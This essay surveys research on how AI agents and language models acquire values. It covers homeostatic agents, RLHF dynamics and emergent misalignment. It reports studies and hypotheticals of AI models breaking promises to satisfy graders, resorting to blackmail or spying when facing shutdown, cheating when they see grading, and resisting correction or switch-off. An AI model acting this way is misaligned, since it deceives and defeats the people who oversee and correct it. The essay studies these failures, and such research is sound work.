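*Dynamic Normativity* (Corrêa, 2024), a dissertation that de Oliveira co-supervised, again takes the dynamical side. It holds that intelligence belongs to the relation between an agent and its environment, and that people leave a record of their values in the surroundings they shape. But Corrêa trained small language models without bodies, called Aira, which had between 124 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The aim was to make them helpful, harmless and honest, a standard that other researchers had already written down.

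Corrêa's dissertation sets three conditions for aligning a system that learns. Designers must combine people's preferences coherently, make those preferences part of what the system learns from, and add safeguards against harmful results. The first condition is hard to meet. In one example, raters rank four replies to a user who asks what to call the assistant. Reply A says "My name is Aira", B says that an AI has no name, C is cheeky, and D is a formal greeting.

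| Share of raters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 33% | A, B, C, D |
| 13% | D, A, B, C |
| 25% | D, A, C, B |
| 29% | B, C, D, A |

If the reply with the most first places wins, the formal greeting wins with 38%. The Borda count, which Corrêa presents as avoiding some of the faults of majority methods, gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. For every 100 raters, the plain answer (A) wins with 175 points, followed by B with 166, D with 143 and C with 116. The raters' opinions are the same in both cases, so which reply the model learns to prefer depends on a rule that somebody chose in advance.

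Corrêa also worried that a crowd might agree on something that harms a minority. The safeguards in the third condition therefore draw on principles that recur in a survey of 200 published guidelines on AI ethics. The project started from doubts about symbolic accounts of value, but it came to rely on written principles where learned preferences seemed most likely to go wrong.

*Dynamic Normativity and Value Alignment* (2025), a reading group's notes on a session with Corrêa, points out that companies already do roughly what the three conditions require. They train a model of human preferences, use it to train the assistant, and filter the assistant's inputs and outputs. The group also noted that a record of past preferences may be of little use in predicting what people will want once AI has changed their circumstances. Corrêa's later work has moved further from bodies and coupling. *Superalignment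 with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér et al., 2025), a workshop paper Corrêa co-wrote, proposes training a very capable model to break hard tasks into pieces that people can still guide.

### Frozen specifications

In *The Specification Trap* (2026, revised from a 2025 paper), Austin Spizzirri, a philosopher at Belmont University, tries to say more exactly what is wrong with writing values down. Spizzirri accepts that every mind and every government needs specifications of some kind, but objects to specifications that stop changing, whether they are written principles or learned reward models.

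The trap combines three problems. Records of what people choose do not establish what they ought to choose. Values such as liberty and equality may have no common scale for trading them off. And an AI system can change the world in ways that alter what its instructions mean. Suppose designers train an assistant to get a user's consent before it does anything important. Over months the user comes to trust it, partly because training favoured behaviour that wins trust, and starts to approve actions they would once have refused. The assistant still has consent as its designers understood it, but the approval may no longer be free. Spizzirri argues that collecting more data would not fix this, because the raters would still be using the old concept of consent.

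Spizzirri distinguishes four things that can be fixed: the model's weights, the objective it learns from, human oversight, and the concepts through which it interprets values. A system counts as closed when its objective and concepts are fixed, even if its weights keep changing. Retraining every hour would only replace one fixed target with another. An open system would revise its own objective and concepts through continuing contact with people and the consequences of its actions.

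This is a better diagnosis than Corrêa and de Oliveira's, because it explains why a learned value can go wrong as easily as a written one. But the standard for openness is very demanding. The text of a law is also fixed between amendments, but we don't usually conclude that legislation has failed, since judges interpret the text and legislatures can change it. Developers who revise a model's principles after seeing how it behaves do something similar. Spizzirri accepts that fixed specifications are often good enough for closely supervised tools, and makes the stronger claim only about autonomous systems.

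There is also no working example of an open system. Spizzirri concedes that the objection that "open specification" is vacuous "has force", since the term may only name a solution that nobody has found. Any method for monitoring an open system might itself become fixed, a problem the paper does not solve.

### Emergent values and acquired preferences

In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025), an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, starts from premises that Corrêa and de Oliveira would accept but reaches a gloomier conclusion. Minai argues that a generally intelligent agent and its environment are both complex dynamical systems. The agent's values will emerge from their interaction, may change as it learns, and could be incomprehensible to us because its body and senses may be nothing like ours. A written constitution cannot prevent this, because it covers only what its writers could imagine.

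Minai therefore thinks the best we can hope for is *bounded alignment*, meaning that an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. We expect about the same of well-behaved people and trained animals, but this standard is less reassuring for software. If an agent acts acceptably 99.99% of the time and its copies together make a million decisions a day, they will act unacceptably 100 times a day.

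Minai proposes teaching values in stages from the start, as parents do, instead of training a capable model first and teaching it values afterwards. Spizzirri also favours a developmental approach, but wants values to stay open to revision, whereas Minai hopes to embed them so deeply that the agent would find violating or erasing them intolerable. Deeply embedded values would be safer if the teaching went well, but any mistakes would be much harder to repair.

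In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen (2026) agrees that nobody can write human values down completely, but is far less worried about it. Heylighen points out that a shopper may care about sustainability, price, safety, beauty and many other things, most of them without noticing. Even 24 criteria form 276 pairs that might conflict. Heylighen also cites Ashby's view that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within limits, which no single score can capture.

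Heylighen traces values to the need of living things to keep producing and repairing themselves. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, its sense of taste stands in for natural selection by rejecting food that might have killed it. A language model has no need to maintain itself. It has *acquired preferences*, absorbed from human text and feedback, but no *inherent values*. Heylighen concludes that it has no drive to dominate anyone. Since people mostly write in ways their readers find morally acceptable, a model that predicts their text will tend to give acceptable answers too. Heylighen argues that the orthogonality thesis fails for such models because they learn knowledge and values together.

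The distinction is useful, but it provides less safety than Heylighen suggests. Human writing also includes propaganda, threats and the speeches of fictional murderers. Corrêa says that language models without further training align with "nothing and everything", since they continue whatever text they receive. An agent can also do harm without a drive of its own. Heylighen describes an assistant that tries to save its user's job by finding material to blackmail the user's boss.

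Heylighen's account also raises a concern about Corrêa and de Oliveira's proposal. If inherent values come from having a vulnerable body to maintain, an agent built with such a body might care about things as animals do. But Heylighen attributes selfishness and the desire for power to the same evolutionary history that made animals care about things.

### What the designer still writes

The phrase "values that nobody writes down" suggests a sharp division between two kinds of agent. In practice, designers write something in every case.

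| Agent | What the designer writes | What nobody writes |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | The rules, the test for success and the terms they use | What follows when the rules combine in a new situation |
| Evolved agent | The scoring formula, the body, the senses and the test world | The network's weights and the cues it comes to rely on |
| Self-regulating agent | Which internal quantities matter, their safe limits, and how behaviour changes when they go outside them | The habits that keep those quantities within limits |
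| Model trained on human ratings | Instructions to raters, the choice of raters and questions, and the method of combining ratings | The learned standard of a good answer |
| Model trained on a written constitution | The principles, and the procedure for judging answers by them | How the model weighs principles that conflict in a particular case |

Between the first row and the second, the designer moves from writing behaviour to writing the conditions that select it. The designer no longer has to foresee every situation, but the result is harder to predict. Beer's scoring formula fit on one line, but finding out what the agent had learned from it took a long analysis. The last row is a mixture, because its principles are symbols that people can read, but the model's way of applying them is not written in readable symbols.

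The designer still has to make a judgement about values even when an agent's aims change throughout its life. *Alignment as a Dynamic Process* proposes that the designer of such an agent should write a "meta-function", which guides its developing aims towards an equilibrium that suits human values. The designer then has to decide which equilibria are acceptable.

### Having values and having good ones

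Even a complete dynamical theory of how people come to value things would not show which things are worth valuing. Corrêa and de Oliveira cite Hume on this point, so they are better read as proposing that an agent will grasp our values more reliably if it learns them as we do, not as deriving what is worth valuing from how people come to value it. But people learn cruelty and prejudice in the same way. Dreyfus's account of expertise applies as much to a skilled con artist as to a good nurse, since both read other people fluently.

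Copying human preferences more faithfully would not close this gap. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes aligning AI instead with the standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good assistant. That seems more promising for a system with a definite job, but somebody must still say what a good assistant does, and people will disagree.

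A second objection is that norms that arise from an agent's own dynamics may differ from ours. The equation dx/dt = x − x³ has equally stable states at −1 and 1, and nothing in it makes either state better. A stable tendency will persist even if it is harmful. A hospital robot that kept its own battery charged might come to treat every socket as a resource, including the one that powers a ventilator. Its designers could train it in an environment that discourages this, but they would first have to know that ventilators matter more than batteries.

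Spizzirri acknowledges that an agent's values could drift from ours, but thinks the risk is manageable because people can watch the agent develop and intervene, as parents and psychologists do with children. This works with children partly because adults were once children and have seen many others grow up. Nobody has comparable experience with artificial agents, and if Minai is right about how alien they could be, the signs of healthy development may be hard to recognise.

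Writing values down also has an advantage that the dynamical argument tends to overlook. People can read a written principle, object to it, propose a better one, and compare it with what the agent did. The public can't debate several billion weights in this way. This advantage is limited because a published constitution shows what the developers wanted, not what the model learned, and Heylighen is right that much of what we value is never put into words.

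A written rule can be the mechanism that produces behaviour, as in Shakey's planner, or the standard by which people judge behaviour that something else produced. Experienced drivers do not consult the traffic code as they drive, yet a court can use it to decide who caused a crash. Dreyfus's critique applies to rules as mechanisms and gives no reason to stop using them as standards. An agent whose values emerge in ways that nobody planned needs such a standard more than a rule-based program does.

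In some cases it may be worth building a rule into the agent itself. *Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that training agents by scoring their behaviour tends to select for agents that comply when they are being evaluated. It recommends building the most important prohibitions into a system's architecture, so that the forbidden options are unavailable, and leaving vaguer norms to trained dispositions and oversight. A bank can follow this advice by giving its assistant no means of transferring money. It cannot do the same for honesty, because an assistant that can talk to customers can also mislead them.

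## Simulated agents that maintain their own norms

Some researchers have tried to build agents that need only limits on their internal condition, not a description of good behaviour. The idea comes from Ross Ashby, who called a quantity *essential* if an animal's survival depends closely on it. Examples are the oxygen in its blood and the heat on its skin, though the heat may only warn of danger. In Ashby's view, behaviour is adaptive if it keeps these quantities within their limits.

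### Ashby's homeostat

In 1948 Ashby built the *homeostat*, a machine with four units that each acted electrically on the others. Each unit had a needle, and if the needle moved too far from the centre, the unit's switch changed to another of its 25 random settings, which altered how the other units affected that unit. The four switches together allowed 25⁴, or 390,625, wirings.

A version with two units shows how it worked:

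dx/dt = −x + ay and dy/dt = −y + bx

Suppose that a and b can each be 2 or −2. If their signs differ, any disturbance dies away. If their signs match, a typical disturbance grows as e^t until x or y leaves its limits. The machine then picks new values of a and b at random, waits, and picks again if x or y is still outside. Half the possible pairs are stable, so it needs two picks on average. If an experimenter reverses one wire, which flips the sign of a or b, the machine becomes unstable and finds a new stable pair in the same way. Nothing in the machine specifies that the signs should differ. It keeps a stable pair because a stable pair never triggers a new pick.

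Ashby called this property *ultrastability*. According to Williams, whose thesis includes a simulated homeostat, Ashby based a theory of mammalian learning on it. But random search becomes very slow in large systems. If 20 quantities each have an even chance of being stable on any pick, and all must be stable on the same pick, the machine needs about a million picks. If each quantity can keep a stable setting while the others continue searching, the machine needs about six. Ashby therefore thought that a brain must have parts that can stabilize more or less separately.

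### Swapping an agent's sensors

Ezequiel Di Paolo's *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000) applied Ashby's idea to a simulated robot that seeks light. Its network is of the kind Beer used, except that its connections can change during the robot's life. Barandiaran (2004), in *Adaptive Behaviour, Autonomy and Value systems*, gives the rule for the connection from neuron i to neuron j as

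Δwᵢⱼ = ηᵢⱼ pⱼ zᵢ zⱼ

Here zᵢ and zⱼ are the two neurons' firing rates, and ηᵢⱼ is a learning rate. The factor pⱼ is zero while the receiving neuron's activity is between −2 and 2, which corresponds to 12% to 88% of its maximum firing rate. The connection weakens above that range and strengthens below it.

Di Paolo evolved robots to approach a series of lights while keeping their neurons within bounds, and then subjected them to changes that evolution had not prepared them for. When their left and right sensors were swapped, the robots could no longer reach the lights. In most cases this pushed neurons out of bounds, so their connections began to change, and after a long period of failure the robots approached lights again. They also eventually adapted to large changes in the strength of their sensors and motors.

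Light is not part of the rule, so a robot's neurons could in principle return to their bounds while it sat in the dark. Recovery depends on evolution having linked stable neurons to successful behaviour. In *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) report this link in only some of the agents. If the neurons stay within bounds after the sensors are swapped, the rule does not change the connections. In *When Can Activity-Dependent Homeostatic Plasticity Maintain Circuit-Level Dynamic Properties*, Stolting and Beer (2025) note more generally that a moderate average level of activity in a circuit is often not enough to produce the required behaviour.

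Santos, Husbands and Froese (2010), in *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions*, timed the recovery in a similar agent with three neurons, swapping its sensors every 250 seconds. At first the agent mostly turned on the spot when its sensors were swapped. Its performance in that condition improved steadily over 10,000 seconds, half of them spent with swapped sensors. By then it could handle both arrangements without its neurons leaving their bounds.

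This result is less impressive than Di Paolo's, because Santos and colleagues evolved their agents to adapt. Their scoring formula rewarded an agent for doing badly with swapped sensors in the first half of its life and well in the second, so the slow recovery may be due to the formula as much as to the mechanism.

### A value system that nobody installed

Di Paolo's robots kept their neurons within bounds, but they did not need to eat. Barandiaran gave an agent an energy level that started at 100 units and fell by one per unit of time. The agent's world contained two foods. One added five units of energy per unit of time, and the other, which was poisonous, removed five. Which food was poisonous varied from trial to trial. The evolutionary score was the agent's average energy, so it did not specify which food to eat or how to find it.

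After 3,000 generations, the best agent always tried A first. If A was poisonous, it came to prefer B. Its connections developed the same way until the first meal, then took one of two courses depending on the food. When Barandiaran took connections that had developed while A was good and tested them where A was poisonous, the agent kept returning to A. The signal for food quality acted mainly through one of the two neurons that drove the motors, and cutting the signal to that neuron destroyed the adaptive behaviour. Barandiaran concluded that the neuron acted as a *value system*, a part that adjusts the agent's behaviour according to what helps or harms it, although nobody had assigned it that role.

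But the agent could not relearn if the foods changed after this early period, and its behaviour broke down in trials several times longer than those used in evolution. In a second experiment, the foods changed places partway through each trial. The best agent coped well, but preventing its connections from changing made no difference. It simply approached both foods and stayed near the good one.

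The penalty for neurons that left their bounds was also hard to set. When Barandiaran made it high, agents met their internal norm by standing still, which avoided disturbing their neurons.

### Why autonomy is not just another function

Di Paolo and Iizuka asked what an agent would need to set its own goals. They first describe an obvious design that they consider a mistake. It starts with a version of Beer's agent that catches circles when an external signal is 0 and diamonds when it is 1, then adds a small oscillating circuit that sets the signal according to its own rhythm and what the agent sees. The resulting agent sometimes catches circles and sometimes avoids them, and an observer might call it capricious.

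They object that the added circuit does the job of the human controller it replaced, and could just as well operate the agent by remote control from another room. They conclude that autonomy is a property of how the whole system is organised, rather than something the system does, which a designer could add as a module.

Their preferred model has no such module. A robot can approach either of two lights, and each of its neurons has two ranges of activity in which that neuron's connections stay fixed. Evolution linked one range to approaching light A and the other to approaching light B. When both lights were present, the robot went to B for the first 25 presentations, then to A for about 35, and then switched again. In the middle of one of these periods, it sought the light it currently preferred even if that light was out of view and the other was directly ahead. Near a switch from one light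 to the other, its choice depended on where the lights were.

This is a good model of how a preference can last and then change. But Di Paolo and Iizuka say the robot is not yet autonomous, because they set the two ranges arbitrarily and nothing in the robot's life could alter them.

### Rewards that depend on need

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning*, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin set out in 2011 and 2014, makes the link between internal needs and behaviour explicit. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of the theory, explains that it defines reward as a reduction in *drive*, the distance between the agent's internal state and a set point. If D is the drive, the reward at each step is, up to a constant factor,

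r = D(before) − D(after)

The same meal can be good or bad for an agent, depending on the agent's condition. Suppose the set point for energy is 100. An agent at 60 that eats 30 units gets a reward of 30, because its drive falls from 40 to 10. If it eats another 30, its energy rises to 120, its drive rises to 20, and its reward is −10.

Reinforcement learning usually counts later rewards for less, multiplying them by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay. The total of all future rewards then works out as

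D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

This is the present drive minus a weighted average of future drives. To maximise it, the agent has to stay close to its set point. Going hungry to enjoy a later meal does not increase the total, because the hunger subtracts at least as much as the meal adds. The cleaning robot that emptied its container and sucked up the same dirt again would gain nothing under this kind of reward. An agent could still cheat by tampering with the sensor that measures its internal state.

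Keramati and Gutkin designed this reward by hand, but *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) shows that a general theorem about such problems yields the same reward. Recent applications have mostly been small. In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026), a signal that grows with an agent's internal deficits discourages wasteful actions, but it adjusts the agent's learning and is not a set-point reward.

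*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) tested whether agents with needs would help each other. In one condition, an agent could observe its partner's internal state. In another, the partner's state directly affected the agent's own. The agents helped each other only in the second condition, so the researchers had to build in the connection that made a partner's need matter.

### Must a system be at risk to care?

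The enactive account of norms makes the stronger claim that things can be good or bad *for* a system only if it has to keep itself going. Di Paolo and Iizuka define an autonomous system as a network of processes that depend on one another and would run down without the network. In the standard example, sugar is good for a bacterium, whatever any observer thinks, because the bacterium would fall apart without it. A thermostat doesn't have to keep itself going, so its target temperature matters only to the people in the house.

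Barandiaran uses this account against the theory that a trait's function is whatever evolution selected it for. On that theory, the changes that let Di Paolo's robot recover from swapped sensors have no function, since evolution never selected for such a recovery. Basing functions on self-maintenance has the advantage that new behaviour can have a function the first time it occurs. But a candle flame also sustains itself, by melting the wax that feeds it, and few people think anything is good for a flame. Barandiaran answers that living things, unlike flames, actively change the conditions they depend on.

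By this standard the simulations only model caring. Barandiaran's agents did not even die when they ran out of energy. Some scored below zero, so the program evidently kept running them with negative energy.

*On the possibility of deep alignment* (Kiefer, 2025) argues that no agent running on an ordinary digital computer can truly care about anything. Engineers design digital hardware to suppress physical fluctuations, so that each component is reliably 0 or 1. The program has no essential connection to the electrons that carry it and can outlive the machine. In a living brain, according to Kiefer, fluctuations in the cells are part of what the animal believes and wants. Giving a digital agent homeostatic goals would not help, because its program would still be a fixed law that the agent had no motive of its own to change.

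Part of this conclusion follows from Kiefer's definitions, which make agency roughly the same thing as life. The argument about fluctuations is also weak. Kiefer accepts that replacing a program's pseudo-random numbers with physical noise would be a first step towards the right kind of system. But an agent could behave the same way with either source of randomness, and it is hard to see why physical noise would bring it closer to caring. Kiefer also concedes that, on this account, plankton are deeply aligned with human beings. Di Paolo and Iizuka are more cautious, leaving open whether a non-living system could be autonomous and whether a system must physically build itself to have the higher forms of autonomy.

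There is a danger that an agent that has learned to protect its power supply will resist losing it, whether or not the agent cares about losing it.

### Set points and the off switch

In all these models, somebody still chose what the agent must maintain. Ashby set the limits on the needles, Di Paolo the bounds on the neurons, and Barandiaran the energy requirements. Di Paolo and Iizuka think more sophisticated autonomy may require more design work.

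Set points have one safety advantage over quantities that an agent should increase without limit. Kiefer suggests that a "paperclip stabilizer" would be less threatening than the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical agent that turns everything it can into paperclips. However, Kiefer notes that a homeostatic goal could lead a system to "want" to avoid death.

Whether an agent prefers to stay on depends on how the designer counts being switched off. Suppose the set point for energy is 100 and the agent expects an average drive of 20 if it keeps running. If being switched off counts as having no energy forever, its drive would then be 100, so staying on is worth 80 more than being switched off. If the rewards simply stop, being switched off is worth 0 and staying on is worth D₀ − 20, where D₀ is the agent's present drive. An agent with a present drive of 50 would then prefer to stay on, but one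 exactly at its set point would prefer to be switched off. An operator would want an agent to be neutral about being switched off, and neither of these agents is.

The enactive account makes this harder to fix. If caring requires that a system's purpose matter to the system itself, a designer cannot make that purpose neutral without removing the basis for caring. Kiefer replies that self-preservation is not the essence of life, since living things also change and sometimes give up their present form. People do risk their lives for others and accept criticism, but an engineer would still not know from this how to build a machine that does the same.

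Correcting these agents raises a similar problem. If an operator wants to lower the set point from 100 to 50, an agent that judges the change by its present set point will expect to end up with a drive of 50, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Di Paolo's robot can't anticipate a change in this way, but its mechanism responds to any disturbance that pushes its neurons out of bounds. If an operator rewired its sensors to keep it away from a dangerous light, the same neural changes that let it recover from swapped sensors might lead it back to the light.

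## How values form and shift in trained language models

Large language models are the most capable agents whose values are largely learned, though they have no battery charge or body temperature to keep within limits. A model first learns to continue text of every kind, and its developers then train it to behave like a particular character, usually a helpful and honest assistant. Its values, as the term is used here, are the tendencies in how it acts when considerations conflict, whether or not anything matters to it.

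A language model's tendencies can shift on two timescales. Training changes the model's weights over days or weeks. During a conversation the weights normally stay fixed, but the text grows and the model's internal activity changes with it.

### Learning from ratings and from a constitution

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to score answers so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

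1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

The assistant then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty of strength β reduces how far training moves the assistant from the starting model.

If raters prefer a flattering answer to a blunt one 60% of the time, the reward model will score flattery about 0.405 higher. Training that reaches the best balance between that score and the penalty for moving away from the original model multiplies the original odds of flattery by e^(0.405/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. A model that began by flattering half the time would end up with odds of e^(0.405/β) to 1 in favor of flattery.

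| Penalty β | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

A mild preference among raters can therefore become a nearly fixed habit in the model, depending on a number the raters don't see. Ratings also don't record the reason for a preference, so a rater who likes an answer because it is true and one who likes it because it sounds confident give it the same rating. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, point out that the method works the same way whatever values the preferences express.

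A written constitution puts some of the choices about a model's values into text. In *constitutional AI*, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises its own answers against written principles, rewrites them, and learns from the improved versions. A model also compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its judgments replace many of the human ratings. What the principles apply to and how much each one counts still have to be settled in training. For example, "be honest" and "be kind" do not determine what to tell a beginner about a bad poem.

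*Norms at a Price* raises a deeper problem. Suppose one email agent never forwards private messages, and another forwards some, but only when nobody is reviewing its traffic. If training scores only reviewed traffic, both agents get the same score, and no update can favour the first. Secret tests don't solve this, because they are scored too. Giving the agent a constitution to read doesn't solve it either, according to the paper, because the agent might have learned to follow the text only where doing so is rewarded.

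On this argument, good scores cannot prove that a network will behave well unconditionally, but this doesn't mean it is likely to behave well only under some conditions. The paper accepts that the outcome depends on what the network learns most easily, and that this is unsettled. The rest of the evidence is largely about which behavior networks learn when both would score well.

### How traits spread during training

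Training rewards whole answers, and an answer has many features besides the one that earned the reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how such features spread. Let s be how much of some trait an answer shows, and let ω be the factor by which one training step changes that answer's probability. The change in the average level of the trait is then

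ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance is positive if the answers that show the trait become more likely. For example, suppose 20% of answers flatter the user, and one step multiplies the probability of each flattering answer by 1.2 and of every other answer by 0.95. The share of flattering answers rises to 24%, and the covariance is 0.04. George Price published this equation in 1970 to describe natural selection. The equation needs a second term if an answer's trait score can also change, as it can when the trait is a pattern inside the network.

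Soubki and colleagues tested a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", and only correct answers earned a reward. They varied how often the hints were right during training, then gave the models wrong hints.

| Training hints that were right | Effect of a wrong hint after training |
|---|---|
| No hints, 10% or 25% | Close to none |
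| 50%, 75% or 90% | The model follows almost every one |

The questions had four options, so a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random guess. A hint that is right half the time can be more accurate than a weak model's own arithmetic. The reward accurately measured what the researchers asked for, but the model still learned to defer to whoever gave the hint.

The equation matched the change in this habit to within 0.033. Because it follows from the definitions, it must hold for any training method, so the close match shows only that the researchers estimated its terms well. As they say, it accounts for past changes and doesn't forecast later ones. A second experiment came closer to a forecast. The researchers tracked 15 internal features of another model as it learned to solve word problems. Features associated with correct answers at the start generally became more active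 within the first few steps, and those associated with wrong answers became less active.

### Two competing traits

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, introduces *trait selection decomposition*, a framework that aims to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common, so that developers can change the pressures that favour bad traits. Redwood Research had already described the underlying idea, which is that a pattern of thinking spreads to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets the pattern selected, and that its starting probability also matters.

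The simplest case has two traits. Suppose that in a share p of its attempts a model reasons about what the grader wants, and that in the rest it relies on skills specific to the task. If the average rewards are R and S, the standard equation for selection is

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(R − S)

The odds p/(1 − p) then grow exponentially at the rate R − S. If R − S is 0.2, a trait that starts at 1% takes about 23 time units to reach 50%. A trait that starts at zero never spreads. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls the advantage of a head start "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

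The difference in reward may not last, because the model also gets better at the task. Suppose that reasoning about the grader always gets a reward of 0.8, while task-specific skill starts at 0.4 and closes the gap at a rate of 0.2 per time unit. Now suppose the same total amount of practice is split evenly across n kinds of task. Reasoning about the grader carries over from one kind to another, but task-specific skills do not. Each skill therefore gets only 1/n of the practice, and the gap closes n times more slowly. The table shows the final value of p.

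| Kinds of task | Final share, starting from 1% | Final share, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 36% | 5% |
| 3 | 80% | 29% |
| 4 | 97% | 75% |

In this example, more varied training favours the strategy that works everywhere. *Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reached the same conclusion with a fuller model in which both strategies improve with practice. The post warns against taking its details too seriously, since it assumes, for example, that getting better at the task doesn't help a model that also thinks about the grader.

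The selection equation is an idealisation too. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) notes that ordinary gradient ascent, which adjusts the scores behind a model's probabilities, follows a different equation. With two traits, this equation has an extra factor of 2p(1 − p), so a rare trait spreads much more slowly. With a difference of 0.2, it takes about 270 time units to go from 1% to 50%, instead of 23.

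These equations also show when training has an attractor. In the last table, selection stops because the two strategies now earn the same reward. Every value of p is then a resting state, and if something pushes p from 36% to 50%, it stays at 50%. Adding the penalty for departing from the original model changes this. If L is the logarithm of the odds and L₀ is its original value, then

dL/dt = (R − S) − β(L − L₀)

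For a fixed difference in reward, L now has an attractor at L₀ + (R − S)/β, and a disturbance shrinks as e^(−βt). This has the same form as the leaky preference in decision field theory. So the penalty creates the pull towards a particular balance of traits, and without the penalty, the reward cannot restore a balance between traits that are rewarded equally.

### Learning to please the grader

A model that does what its developers intend and one that does what its grader rewards behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about the grader in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other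 copy's documents reversed the two preferences. They used training rather than putting this information in the prompt because a capable model might recognise a test and choose whatever it thought the testers wanted.

The models were snapshots from one capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

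| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A set of 14 coding tests counts against the possibility that the late snapshot just absorbed the documents better. The documents in those tests described harmless style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the run, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. When the conflict was between two other authorities, the models' sensitivity changed comparatively little. The trend toward the grader was stronger on some tests than on others.

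In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training that taught it to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can increase this tendency, and that it may be hard to remove because training does not penalise a model that predicts its grader correctly. This matches the two-trait example, which had a resting state but no attractor. The experiment does not show how the released o3 would behave, since OpenAI gave that version safety training.

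The late snapshot's tendency is also hard to describe as a stored goal. Whether the snapshot kept the promise depended on what it believed about the grader, so the constant element was the relation between belief and behaviour. A symbolic theorist could call this relation the rule "do what the grader rewards", while a dynamicist could call it sensitivity to a parameter. The experiment measures how strong the relation is, and its results fit either description.

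### Teaching the reasons

If scored behaviour does not fully determine a model's values, the text it is given may help to do so. To test this, Chloe Li and colleagues started with two identical models. They gave one model documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese and disliking Brie de Meaux, by pro-American values. They gave the other documents that explained the same preferences by affordability. They then trained both models on those stated preferences. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that the first model went on to take pro-American positions on policy, while the second came to favour accessible products in art and fashion.

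The examples of behaviour were the same, so the difference must have come from the documents. This partly answers *Norms at a Price*, which treats scored behaviour as the only way training can install a norm. A model can also acquire norms from documents it learns to predict, though this doesn't guarantee that it will act on them when its behaviour isn't scored.

In Li's main safety test, an AI agent learned that someone was about to shut it down and could resort to blackmail or spying. Training on documents that explained the intended values, and then on examples, cut the average rate of misconduct from 54% to 7% in one model and from 68% to 5% in another. A rival method, which trains models to reason about written rules, left the rates at 14% and 48%. Specifications that gave reasons generalized better than lists of rules, which models sometimes reinterpreted to excuse harm. For instance,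 a model could treat its own deletion as an irreversible action that a rule forbade. Li's team had not tested whether the effect survives heavy reinforcement learning, where Højmark and colleagues found problems.

Anthropic reported similar results in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), by Jon Kutasov and colleagues. After they trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, the models' own misconduct in a test with fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

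Value training can transfer broadly without a constitution. OpenAI researchers mixed a small amount of training in traits such as truthfulness and fairness into ordinary reinforcement learning, and the model improved on 44 of 53 independent tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on tests of deception. Nobody has directly compared this method with Anthropic's. Under both methods, people still have to decide what counts as fair, and Spizzirri's objection to specifications that stop changing still applies to both.

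### When narrow training changes everything

Bad conduct learned in one task can spread to others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. The trained model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of open questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The trained model advised one bored user to try expired medicines. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

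When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on security, the model learned to write the same kind of code without becoming hostile in other contexts. As in the cheese experiment, training on similar behaviour led to different values because the context suggested different explanations for it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a model that was trained to give birds their nineteenth-century names and began to express nineteenth-century opinions about women.

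Misconduct learned in training does not always spread to other situations. In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude in the worst environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. Astral Codex Ten reports that this "Hacker Opus" cheated inventively on graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary model on tests that involved no hacking or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, for example. But it misbehaved on these tests too if the prompt said that its answer would be graded and the grader was in plain view. The training had produced a second way of behaving that this cue switched on. This fits Højmark's finding that what a model believes about grading controls its behaviour, and it is reassuring only if models can tell correctly when nobody is grading them.

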